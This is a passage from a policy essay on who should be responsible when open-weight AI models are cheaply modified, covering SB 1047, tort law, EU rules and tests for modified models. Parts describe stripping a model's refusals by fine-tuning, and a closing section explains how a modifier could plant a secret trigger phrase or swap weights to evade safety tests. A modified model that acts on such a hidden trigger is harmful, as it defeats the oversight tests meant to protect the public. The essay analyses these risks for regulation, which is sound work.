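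The final text dealt with that problem by disregarding information that an ordinary person could get only from covered models or their derivatives. It also excluded harm from a combination of models if the covered model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause it. This exclusion protects A if C could have caused as much harm with B's model alone. If A's model supplied planning skills that B's lacked, the exclusion does not apply, and A would have to argue that it took reasonable care and could not have known what B would release.

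### Causing and materially enabling

The final bill also covered only harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had "caused or materially enabled". Mowshowitz reads "materially enabled" as a significant contribution that made a real difference to the outcome. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway.

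This requirement answers one of Pope's objections. He cited an FBI report of about $12.5 billion in cybercrime losses in 2023. If 5 percent of criminals used the best open model, they would cause $625 million of damage with it, more than the bill's $500 million threshold, even if the model had not increased the losses at all. But a model that does not increase the losses has not materially enabled them, and ordinary cybercrime was not on the bill's list of harms anyway.

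But if courts ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway, developers can again make the excuse that the criminals would have used a rival's model. After an attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could point to DeepSeek's similarly capable model, and DeepSeek could point to Moonshot's if its own model were used. The excuse is partly true, since the second of two similar releases adds little danger. But the two releases together could add a great deal of danger, and if courts accepted the excuse from everyone, no developer would have a reason to hold back. Comparing each model only with safe alternatives avoids this problem, if someone has tested the alternatives independently.

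### What the developer could foresee

Premise 3 is strongest when the modification removes safeguards. Mowshowitz advised open-weight developers to assume that a malicious user's first step will be to remove the model's refusals, so a safety plan that relies on them will fail. He said the same of withholding a small set of dangerous data, because someone could add it back. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes open release as irreversibly giving the world all of a model's capabilities, including any that malicious fine-tuning might bring out.

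Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, also gives the best reasons to limit the premise. People can adapt a general-purpose model to so many tasks that its developer cannot foresee every dangerous adaptation, and they may discover the most effective ways to draw out its abilities only after release. In his example, a developer gives a university the weights of its newest model to fine-tune for diagnosing rare diseases. The university fine-tunes it carelessly, and a patient is misdiagnosed. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had some reason to distrust the university.

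Both points can be true, because they concern different changes. Any competent developer can foresee that someone will remove refusals, and can test the result cheaply before release. It can foresee that people will make mistakes, but not the university's particular error. A training method invented two years later falls between the two. The developer could not have tested it, but could have left a margin for unknown methods, like the safety buffer Davidson and colleagues proposed. Premise 3 therefore holds for known, cheap attacks and weakens as the change requires more skill, new data or a new discovery.

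### The user who intends harm

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill partly because it thought developers would be held liable for uses they could not control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the Chamber as arguing that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm", and not pass automatically to a developer that could not foresee or block every misuse.

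The Chamber was right that liability should not be automatic, and the final bill did not make it automatic. But the user's guilt does not by itself clear the developer. A pharmacist who leaves poisons on an open shelf may share responsibility if someone takes them and kills with them, even though the pharmacist did not intend the killing.

Holding only the user liable also has a practical problem. Most of the harms covered by SB 1047 had to involve mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Hardly any individual could pay damages on that scale, and the threat of a lawsuit will not deter someone who is willing to commit mass murder. Victims would go without compensation, and the developer would have less reason to take care. The Chamber's position works better when the modifier is a bank or a hospital chain, which can test its own version, buy insurance and pay damages.

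A stronger version of the position would exempt base-model developers from liability altogether. Ramakrishnan cites a post by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who would limit liability to specific applications designed for particular customers. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible, in both law and policy, to say that developers should have no liability for foreseeable misuse or modification, but he leaves open how much they should have.

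### Open release and the missing premise

Open-weight developers object that, unlike companies that keep their weights private, they cannot control what other people do with copies of their models. If both kinds of developer must answer for cheap changes, only those that keep their weights private can realistically comply, and the duty becomes a ban on open release above some level of capability.

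Mowshowitz conceded that holding open-weight developers responsible could block some models whose release would do more good than harm. He also accepted that it might cap the capabilities of open models at some unknown level above GPT-4, and that the cap might not apply to closed ones. But he thought it would be worse if any fine-tuning at all ended the original developer's responsibility, because open models would then in effect have no rules. A developer could add safeguards so crude that they made the model nearly useless, knowing that users would remove them in minutes.

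Developers' lack of control over a model after release is a good reason not to require safeguards they cannot provide. SB 1047 accordingly required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, and to report safety incidents involving only those copies and the original model. But developers still have full control before release, and being unable to correct a mistake later gives them more reason to look for it in advance. Their lack of control after release therefore does little to justify relaxing their earlier duties.

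The objection is right that the numbered argument leaves out the benefits of release. Ramakrishnan lists several. Outside researchers can study how a model works internally, which they generally cannot do through a company's online service. Open weights may reduce the power of a few large companies, and American open models may compete with those of authoritarian states. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, and Ramakrishnan considers it an open question which side gains more.

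The conclusion therefore needs another premise, that the benefits of releasing the weights did not justify the danger. This will often be true of a model that anyone can turn into a competent guide to biological weapons for $100, because the developer could provide many of the benefits more safely by giving the weights to trusted researchers and offering everyone else access through its own servers. The premise is much less certain for a hacking tool when attackers already have several similar ones.

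### Reasonable care

SB 1047's standard allowed this weighing. The August text required reasonable care instead of reasonable assurance, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation. A developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, but it did not have to prove that the model was safe or prevent every harm.

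Lawyers sometimes express reasonable care as an inequality. A person should take a precaution if:

B < P × L

A precaution is justified when its burden (B) is less than the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose that keeping a model on the company's servers, instead of publishing its weights, costs the company and the public $200 million in lost benefits. If this lowers the chance of a $50 billion catastrophe by one in a thousand, the precaution is worth $50 million and the developer may reasonably publish. If the reduction is one in a hundred, the precaution is worth $500 million and the developer should keep the weights on its servers.

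Nobody can estimate such probabilities accurately, and a tenfold error reverses the answer here. But the calculation does show that a cheap conversion matters, because many more people can make an unsafe variant when it costs $100 instead of $5 million, which makes P larger.

Courts would have had more to go on than a formula. The final text in AGORA listed four relevant considerations:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
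- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks

The comparison with other developers could have weakened the standard. Because OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning tests were unusual, a company that ran none could have argued that it was no worse than most of its competitors. But the bill made none of the four considerations conclusive, so a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

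The maximum fine was 10 percent of the market cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model whose training used $100 million of computing, a first violation could therefore bring a fine of up to $10 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, which might reach hundreds of millions of dollars for a critical harm. A court could order a developer to correct a violation before a disaster occurred.

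### What tort law adds

Despite the veto, injured people can still sue under tort law, which applies unless a statute displaces it, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out. California's general rule, summarised by the Senate Judiciary Committee, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The rule has no computing threshold, and SB 1047 would have left it in force. A developer that released a model dangerously easy to convert could therefore face a negligence claim whether or not any statute called the changed copy a derivative.

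A plaintiff would still have to show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Courts often limit the duty when the immediate wrongdoer is someone else. Ramakrishnan gives the example of car dealers. Courts have ruled that dealers do not have to check that their customers hold valid driving licences. A dealer can foresee that some buyers will drive badly, but judges have hesitated to expose ordinary, useful trade to such claims.

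Makers of component parts have similar protection. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's Supreme Court refused to hold a component's maker liable for the dangers of other companies' products used with it when the component itself was not defective. The court doubted that manufacturers could insure against unknowable risks in any product that might be used with their parts. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern may be even stronger for general-purpose models.

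The component rule fits some modifications better than others. The university's diagnostic model resembles a sound part in a badly made machine, and so does a harmless model that someone has trained on virology at great expense. The rule fits less well when the original model could already explain how to make a weapon but refused to, because the danger was present when the developer released the model and the modifier only removed the refusal. A court that drew this distinction would care much less about how much computing the modifier used than about whether the modifier had restored a dangerous ability or taught a new one.

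Other branches of tort law are less promising. Product liability can hold a manufacturer responsible for a defect, but it usually requires a commercial sale or distribution, so Ramakrishnan expects it not to cover many open-weight releases, which negligence could still cover. Courts have also not settled whether an AI model is a product.

Strict liability would make the developer pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that courts should treat frontier AI development like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, which already carry strict liability. Under such a rule, the developer could not defend itself by showing that it had tested thousands of cheap fine-tunes. The article acknowledges that a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance coverage.

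Ramakrishnan replies that courts have generally imposed strict liability on people who use dangerous things, not on those who sell them. He also objects that a developer collects only part of the benefit from its model, so making it pay for all of the harm would lead it to withhold useful abilities. Supporters of strict liability, such as the law professor Gabriel Weil, answer that the government can subsidise the benefits separately. But a general subsidy for AI development would not give a company a reason to release a particular ability that might get it sued.

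Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of negligence lawsuits may also discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. A company that discovers a $100 attack on its own model creates evidence for a future plaintiff, when it could have claimed ignorance by never looking. This is a strong argument for a statute that requires testing before release, as SB 1047 did. Ramakrishnan likewise concludes that lawsuits cannot replace regulation in advance.

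### The modifier who has no duties

Under SB 1047, someone who made an unsafe variant for $100 would have had no duties, even if they were malicious. The Attorney General could have sued only over violations of the bill, so the state could not have used it to stop that person from publishing the variant.

This gap matters least when the modifier plans an attack. Someone planning mass murder will not write a safety protocol, and criminal law already punishes murder, attempted murder and conspiracy. It can also punish someone who modifies a model for another person's attack, but prosecutors must generally prove that the modifier knew of the plan and meant to help.

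The harder case is a modifier who is indifferent to misuse. Suppose a hobbyist dislikes refusals, removes them from a powerful model and posts the result. A stranger later uses it to attack a water system. The hobbyist had no particular crime in mind, so prosecutors would struggle to prove intent to assist one. The AlienChat convictions in China concerned material that the defendants' own application produced, which is a simpler case than helping a stranger.

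The hobbyist may still have been negligent. But victims would have to identify an anonymous account, show that this copy of the model made a difference, and collect damages from someone who may own very little. If the original developer had taken reasonable care, victims would probably recover nothing from the developer either. A legislature could narrow this gap with a modest duty that applied to certain kinds of changes, whatever they cost.

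### Shared responsibility

More than one party can be responsible. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises an expert panel whose participants listed shared responsibility as one of six tools for aligning AI innovation with public safety. The others included the courts and safe harbours, which protect companies that follow set rules. For modified models, shared responsibility would mean that each party answers for what it could have known and prevented.

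| Party | Before the release or change | After an unsafe variant appears |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Try the cheap attacks, choose a form of release that suits the results, and report dangerous findings to a regulator | Warn likely targets and correct the next model |
| Modifier | Check whether the change has weakened safeguards or added a dangerous ability | Withdraw the model and tell the original developer |
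| Fine-tuning service or hosting site | Screen for obvious attempts to make a dangerous model | Remove copies and cut off the account |
| User | Refrain from using the model to do harm | Face criminal charges and claims for damages |

The developer should report its findings to a regulator rather than publish them in full, because a detailed account of a successful attack would show others how to repeat it. A modifier's checks would have to be proportionate. Someone who has spent $5 teaching a model a company's product names cannot pay for a biological weapons assessment, but can run a short standard test of whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

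An early version of SB 1047 included a form of shared responsibility. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it required a developer that could not certify its model as safe to place reasonable requirements on the developers of derivatives. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could enforce such requirements by closing accounts, but an open-weight developer could only write them into a licence.

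The original developer could not have used such a licence to escape its own liability, because the final bill voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to the model. A licence could still have required a modifier to run tests, but a careless developer would have remained liable to the state. This limit was sensible because a large company could otherwise have made hobbyists accept liability they could not pay for.

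When harm occurs, a court has to divide the damages, and the parties' shares of the computing are little help in doing so. Suppose victims lose $1 billion, and a jury finds the modifier 80 percent at fault and the original developer 20 percent, although the developer paid for almost all the training. Under rules that make each party pay only its own share, the developer pays $200 million, and if the modifier has no money, the victims bear the other $800 million. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full $1 billion from the developer, which may then try to recover $800 million from the modifier.

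When the modifier is penniless or anonymous, dividing responsibility between the modifier and the original developer still leaves most of the loss with either the victims or the developer. Joint and several liability protects the victims, but it makes a slightly careless developer pay for nearly everything. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund could spread that cost, although neither could cover the largest catastrophes.

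Legislators could also offer developers protection in return for openness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), which discusses harm done by AI agents, describes an approach that gives companies immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and transparency. Applied to fine-tuning, this would give developers less reason to avoid looking for cheap attacks. But full immunity would also give them much less reason to fix what the auditors found. A narrower version could cover only attacks that the developer had tried and that independent testers had confirmed did not work. The developer would still be liable for a $100 attack that it knew about, or that any competent tester would have tried.

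## Tests based on what changed

A regulator could base a modifier's duties on how the modified model's behaviour differs from the original's, or on the kind of change made, rather than on what the modifier spent. Either approach could catch cheap changes that a share test misses, but both require someone to examine the model, which is harder than adding up operations.

### Measuring a change in behaviour

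*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a regulator could compare a modified model's behaviour with the original's. Outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. It treats behavioural change as only one consideration in deciding whether a modified model is new.

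The AI Act defines "substantial modification" only for high-risk AI systems, as an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance or its intended purpose. General-purpose models have no intended purpose, so the definition does not carry over to them. A developer could in theory plan for modifications by calculating how far a given amount of fine-tuning can shift a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that does this and doubt that one will appear soon.

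They propose measuring the change afterwards, in four steps:

1. Give the original and modified models the same test questions, each labelled with how much of each ability it demands.
2. Use each model's success at each level of difficulty to estimate its level in four broad abilities.
3. Find the difference between the two models in each ability, ignore whether it is a gain or a loss, and add up the four differences.
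4. Treat the modified model as new if the total passes a threshold, or count that as one sign among several.

The labels and the four abilities come from a companion report by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) on how to tell whether a model is general-purpose, so one set of tests could be used for both questions. The table shows invented results for a model that two companies modify in turn.

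| Ability | Original | After first modifier | After second modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Comprehension and expression | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The first modifier moves the model by 0.5 and the second by 0.4, so the final model is 0.9 from the original. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this measure partly because successive changes add up, provided that no later change reverses an earlier one. They also considered taking only the largest single difference, which would give 0.5 for the final model and ignore the second modifier's work.

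A regulator would still have to choose which model to use for comparison. With a threshold of 0.8, neither company has made a new model if each compares its version with the one it received, but the second company has made one if it compares its version with the original. Share tests have the same problem when several companies modify a model in turn.

If a test ignores the direction of change, a modifier who makes a model much worse at reasoning, perhaps by compressing it to run on a phone, could become the provider of a new model, even though the result may be less dangerous than the original.

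### Comparing individual answers

Two models can have the same abilities and still answer differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore describe a second measure, chance adjusted probability agreement (CAPA), which Goel and colleagues devised for multiple-choice tests. In its simplest form:

similarity = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement is the share of questions on which both models choose the same option. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same scores would do so. For scores a and b on questions with k options, it is:

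chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) ÷ (k − 1)

Suppose two models each score 80 percent on a test with four options per question, and they choose the same option 90 percent of the time. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.013, or about 0.653, so the similarity is about 0.71. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The fuller version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

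In this example the modification changed a tenth of the answers without changing the score. A modification could also change few answers but raise the model's measured ability considerably, for example by making it far better at only the hardest questions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability measure because general-purpose models are defined by the range of tasks they can do, and no practical set of questions could cover them all. They acknowledge that a model that improved at only a few specific tasks would not count as new under this measure. This is a serious weakness because dangerous modifications may be very narrow. For example, training on a few hundred documents about one family of viruses might barely change a model's general reasoning.

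A test that compares capabilities may not detect the removal of safeguards, because the model can do what it could before and has only stopped refusing. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest also profiling the model's propensities, or how it tends to behave, but leave this for future work. A regulator concerned about unsafe variants would need that profile from the start.

### Stand-in measures

Testing every modified model would take a lot of work, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies that might predict how much behaviour has changed. These include the money or computing spent on the modification, the amount and variety of data, and the number of weights changed. A regulator could use absolute amounts or compare them with the size or cost of the original model.

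No single measure works for every method of modifying a model. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, can change its behaviour, but the amount of computing and training data used doesn't measure how much. Some fine-tuning methods also achieve more than others with the same amount of computing. The direction of the change matters too, since adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one.

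A regulator would therefore have to run experiments on each common method. It would choose possible measures, vary them systematically as it applied the modification to several models, and record how much the models' abilities changed. If a measure predicted the change well, the regulator could convert its threshold for behaviour into a threshold for that measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues sketch a trial that would reduce the precision of three older language models to 8, 6 and 4 bits.

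They report no results from this or any other trial. They also set no threshold, because that is mostly a policy choice and they had no data on how many modified models each threshold would catch. The Joint Research Centre (2025) expects the collection of studies to inform work under the AI Act, but this study's method still needs testing. The one-third rule is also a proxy.

### Triggers by type of change

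Williams and colleagues would ask what the modifier did and what it knew. They would first check whether the original model is already regulated. If it isn't, the modifier has no duties, because the aim is to stop people from undermining existing rules, not to bring more models under them.

Anyone who intentionally or knowingly makes a significant change to a regulated model's safeguards has duties, however little the change cost. Williams and colleagues would allow an exemption if the original developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

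A modifier that leaves the safeguards alone still has duties if it has other reasons to believe its change could have created an unacceptable risk. These would include a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, and heavy use of computing, perhaps starting at 10 percent of the amount that brings an original model under the law. That would be 10^24 operations (about $1 million of computing) under the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and 10^25 operations (about $10 million) under the American state laws.

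A modifier with duties would have to register with an authority and describe the original model, the change and the intended use. It would also have to show that the change had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or that safeguards, limits on who could use the model or other measures had dealt with the risk. If the original developer's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) still held after the change, the modifier could rely on it.

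This would give a regulator a legal basis, which SB 1047 lacked, for acting against a hobbyist who strips a model's refusals and posts the result. But the test for safeguards depends on knowledge, so a company that fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and accidentally weakens its refusals has no duty under the test if the company never notices. That spares honest beginners, but it also gives modifiers a reason not to check. Requiring a short refusal test before publication would remove most of that incentive.

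Dangerous new knowledge is harder to define than altered safeguards. Williams and colleagues consider a trigger for fine-tuning on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but note that such data may be impossible to separate cleanly from general biology data. A vaccine laboratory and a terrorist might train models on many of the same papers. A trigger based on improved abilities avoids that problem, but nobody can apply it until training ends.

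### Three policy routes

Williams and colleagues compare three policy routes, and these triggers belong to the first, which regulates modifiers directly. Under this route, the authority can intervene against a risky change, and it could learn from simple registration who is modifying models and how. But there are thousands of modifiers, many of them small, and some would leave the market or ignore the rules.

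The second option is to make original developers responsible for reducing the risks of modification. They could vet customers, specify safe limits in their licences, or leave a margin in their safety tests for likely changes. This keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what some developers already do. But the authority may have no power over a modifier who makes a dangerous change anyway. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent company is not allowed to do, unless legal responsibility depends on who ultimately controls the work.

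Under the third route, governments would clarify how negligence law applies to modifiers or publish voluntary guidance, without adding new regulation. Guidance is quick to issue and lets officials try out a requirement before making it compulsory. Courts might also use the guidance to decide what counts as reasonable care. But it would do little to stop someone who wants an unsafe variant.

Williams and colleagues recommend combining the three measures in stages. They say governments should issue guidance now. Any law on original developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models, work out which changes would create unacceptable risks, and add safeguards where feasible. Meanwhile, governments should investigate whether modified models are causing harm, and regulate some modifiers if the first two measures are not enough.

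The order makes sense for ordinary business modifications, where mistakes can cause small harms before large ones. It makes less sense for weapons, because the first clear evidence that the guidance had failed might be an attack. The safeguard trigger is narrow enough to adopt earlier, since few legitimate businesses need to publish a powerful model with its refusals removed.

### Generic drugs and modified aircraft

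Regulators of medicines and aircraft have long dealt with products that one company designs and another copies or changes. Williams and colleagues describe how a maker of generic drugs must show that its product is equivalent to the brand-name drug. In the United States, for example, the generic must have the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. Changes to an approved drug go through a separate process. In the EU and the UK, a company can make minor changes by notifying the regulator, but needs prior approval for changes that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness.

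Aviation regulation makes a similar distinction. Every aircraft design needs a type certificate, and a company modifying a certified design must get a supplemental one. For example, a company that adds winglets to save fuel must test how they affect the whole aircraft as well as whether they are well made. A fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate.

AI rules modeled on the drug rules could let a modifier compare its model with one that has already passed safety tests, without repeating all the original work. AI rules modeled on the aircraft rules could require tests of the finished model even when the modifier's duties cover only its own change.

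Neither comparison works well for enforcement. Drug makers need factories and airlines need airports, so inspectors know where to find them, but someone can modify an open-weight model on rented chips and distribute a million copies for almost nothing. Both systems also rely on a regulator's approval of the original, and neither the EU nor the three American states require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

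A more modest idea comes from food law. Businesses in the EU must be able to identify who supplied a food product and whom they supplied in turn. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers keep similar records of which model they started from and what they changed. This would help with long chains of modifications.

### The EU Code's safe reference models

The EU's Code of Practice already has a rule similar to the one for generic drugs. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for systemic-risk models, lets a developer compare its model with a "safe reference model", whether or not one descends from the other. The chapter has no category for derivatives.

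A model can serve as the reference for a particular risk if it has passed the Code's full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the model, including its abilities and safeguards, and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models. It assumes this about someone else's model only if the developer has the weights and everything else needed for a full assessment, so downloading the weights may not be enough.

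The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on short tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
- No known difference in abilities, propensities or safeguards would foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

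A developer that meets these conditions can skip outside evaluation for that risk. If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The third condition covers changes that the ability measure does not detect. A version of Llama 3 without refusals might score the same as the original on every test of ability but would fail because its safeguards were weaker, while a harmless legal adaptation could pass.

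However, the Code does not make the person who removed the refusals responsible. It is voluntary, and this chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. The European Commission says there are few such providers, and the Code's lead drafters assumed there would be between 5 and 15. A modifier far below the one-third line would probably never have to make the comparison.

For the same reason, the Code addresses cheap changes mainly through requirements on the original developer. The developer's safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how it plans to release the model. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse the model. If the developer changes the model enough to undermine its earlier safety argument, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the change.

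The comparison could also allow the kind of gradual drift that Wallace and colleagues warned about, because the conditions do not clearly stop a model that passed as similarly safe from becoming the reference for the next one. Comparing each version with the first reference as well as the latest would reveal the drift.

### What counts as part of the model

Tests based on behaviour or type of change need a boundary between the model and the software around it. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents. They collected 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, many of which described a model only by its relation to a system. Their own definition limits the model to its architecture and trained weights and treats everything else as part of the system.

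The boundary can determine whether a legal remedy addresses the problem. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train the underlying model, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained in the model. Companies can also use the boundary to defend themselves. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images, argued that its algorithm was neutral and separate from its database of faces.

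Suppose a modifier connects an open-weight model to a library of virology papers. O'Brien and colleagues found that supplying a model with passages can make up for much of what the original developer filtered out. Under the definition of Sun and colleagues, the model has not changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues also treat tools and prompts as changes to the system rather than to the model. Williams and colleagues, however, count changes to the surrounding software as modifications, so their test could apply.

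A clear definition of the model is useful for assigning paperwork, but a rule about danger should also cover what falls outside that definition. Otherwise, someone modifying a model could avoid the rule by putting the dangerous part in a separate file.

### Computing plus a check for consequences

Hacker and Holweg try to keep the certainty of a compute threshold without relying on it alone. They considered treating every fine-tune as substantial until tests proved otherwise, but thought this would burden small companies. They also rejected treating every small fine-tune as harmless, because training on a little data can change a model's behaviour widely and unexpectedly.

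Under one proposed rule, a modifier becomes a provider if it exceeds the one-third threshold or if a structured review finds a major new risk. The review borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing what could go wrong and ranking each failure by its severity, its likelihood and how easily someone would detect it. Connecting a model to ordinary company files would usually not make the modifier a provider, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency would. Changing the weights to disable refusals would normally count as a substantial modification, even if it took almost no computing.

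The review costs less than full testing because it begins with reasoning about the data and the intended use. But it may count too many modifications as substantial. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model falsely accuses someone of a crime. They would treat the fine-tuning as a substantial modification because the risk was apparent from the data. By that reasoning, many businesses that train models on documents about named people could become providers.

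They limit the consequences by applying the heavier systemic-risk duties to a modifier only if its change affected a systemic risk. But they also argue that anyone who becomes a provider this way should count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must adopt by December 2026. The trigger's vagueness would then matter more, because the trigger would also determine who can be sued. The modifier could owe compensation for deaths, injuries and some damage to consumers' property or data, unless the defect lay outside the part it changed.

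### Who pays for the tests

The cost of testing depends on the kind of test. Suppose a modifier gives the largest Llama 3 model 10,000 automated questions that take 2,000 tokens each. At about 2 operations per weight per token, the test takes 1.6 × 10^19 operations, or $16 of computing at the usual rate. The real cost might be ten times higher, but a small business could still afford it.

Expert testing is much more expensive. Under the Code, suitable evaluators have a doctorate, three years' relevant experience or the equivalent. At least 20 working days is appropriate for testing most risks. Two specialists at an assumed $1,000 a day each would cost $40,000 for 20 days' work on one risk. The Code lists four risks that every developer must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Testing for all four would cost $160,000, excluding computing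 costs, or 320 times the price of a $500 fine-tune.

Charging every modifier for such tests would end most small-scale fine-tuning. It would be better for the original developer to test common kinds of change once and give modifiers a cheap automated check. Only models that fail it would need expert tests. Hacker and Holweg make a similar argument about coding models, where one developer can act at the source so that a thousand companies downstream don't have to. The developer would have to keep some questions about weapons secret, so a public testing service could ask those instead.

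Another difficulty is that a behavioural test can be run only after the modifier has paid for the training, but CERRE argues that companies must anticipate which changes to an AI system will bring new obligations.

### Noise and hidden changes

Behavioural measures are also noisy. Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions about viruses, and on 20 of them one model is right and the other wrong. Even if the models are equally capable, chance could produce a gap in their scores of up to about 4 percentage points in either direction. A small but real increase could therefore pass as the "negligible" increase that the Code permits.

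Adding up absolute differences makes the problem worse, because random errors cannot cancel. If the measured difference in each of the four abilities has a typical random error of 0.1 levels, an unchanged model will on average appear to have moved by about 0.32 levels in total. A regulator could deal with this by testing the original model against itself several times and setting the threshold well above the total differences found.

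Noise matters much less when measuring safeguards. If the original model refuses 195 of 200 dangerous requests and the modified version refuses 6, the change is clear without a statistical test. This is a good reason to measure refusals separately instead of including them in a general score.

Tests can miss a change that the modifier deliberately hides. A modifier could train a model to refuse as usual unless a request contains a secret phrase. An ordinary test would not include the phrase, so the model would appear unchanged. A modifier could also submit one version for testing and publish another. Checking that the published weights match the tested ones would prevent this substitution but would not reveal a secret phrase. Training data and logs might reveal it, if the modifier kept them and handed them over.

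A type-of-change rule would still apply to the person who hid the phrase, because that person knowingly weakened the safeguards. But the authority would first have to discover the change. Cost rules have the same problem, since a $100 run is too small to stand out in a cloud provider's records.

### Four modifications under four tests

The table compares the tests for a regulated open-weight model trained with 10^26 operations. "Responsible" here means having to assess and reduce the danger from the modified version, but not automatically having to pay for any harm it causes.

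The first modifier makes a harmless adaptation, spending $500 to fine-tune the model for customer service while leaving its refusals intact. The second spends $100 to remove the refusals. The third spends $20,000 training the model on virology, knowing that this could help someone make a weapon. The last spends $40 million on 4 × 10^25 operations of general training and greatly improves the model.

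The share test applies either California's 25 percent or Europe's one third as a strict cut-off, since both produce the same results here. The fixed threshold is the one in the final version of SB 1047, read as its drafters probably intended. The behavioural test uses the four broad abilities. The type-of-change test follows Williams and colleagues, who would keep the original developer responsible for planning for foreseeable changes even when the modifier also has duties.

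| Modification | Share test | Fixed threshold | Behavioural test | Type-of-change test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, harmless adaptation | Original developer | Original developer | Original developer | Original developer |
| Cheap removal of safeguards | Original developer | Original developer | Original developer, unless the test also measures refusals | Both |
| Cheap addition of dangerous knowledge | Original developer | Original developer | Probably the original developer, unless the test covers virology | Both |
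| Large retraining | Modifier | Modifier | Modifier | Both |
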